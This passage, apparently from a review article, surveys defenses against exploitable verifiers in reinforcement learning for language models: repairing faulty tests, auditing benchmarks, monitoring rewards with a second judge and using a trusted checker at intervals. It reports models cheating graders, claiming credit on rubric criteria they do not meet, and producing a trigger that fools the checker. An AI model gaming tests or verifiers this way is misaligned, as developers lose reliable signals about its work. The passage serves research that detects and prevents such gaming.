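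Both methods assume that an evaluator's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, although they tolerated the format-dependent errors in this test. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against errors that a model can learn to trigger. The second method failed in a study where the reference answers had the same kinds of mistakes as the model's answers, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. No adjustment of this kind can detect a wrong reference answer.

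### Better tests and regular audits

Repairing faulty tests is often easier than correcting for their errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of MBPP that used 16 sample programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the reward given to wrong code. Elsewhere, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. For models that use tools, stricter grading programs reduced cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of cases without lowering their success rate on the tasks.

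Such repairs cover only the faults that someone has found, and a model in training may find others. A verifier's error rate can also change with the model it checks. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. In another study, researchers trained a model with a weak judge that graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria for which the model newly received credit, the share it didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

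Developers therefore need to measure a verifier's errors on the model's current answers as well as on a fixed test set. Huang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples, score the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. As long as GPT-4o's scores and the training reward rise together, the verifier is probably working. A widening gap between them is a reason to stop the run. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so the comparison works best when the second judge has different weaknesses from the verifier.

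A trusted verifier can also handle some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker at every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued recovered and were only slower. To prevent collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. If the trusted verifier is a person or an expensive model, using it that often would cancel much of the saving from automatic feedback.

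The evidence for all these remedies comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. The studies rarely used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for long tasks in which a model uses tools, although audits have found exploitable weaknesses in such verifiers.
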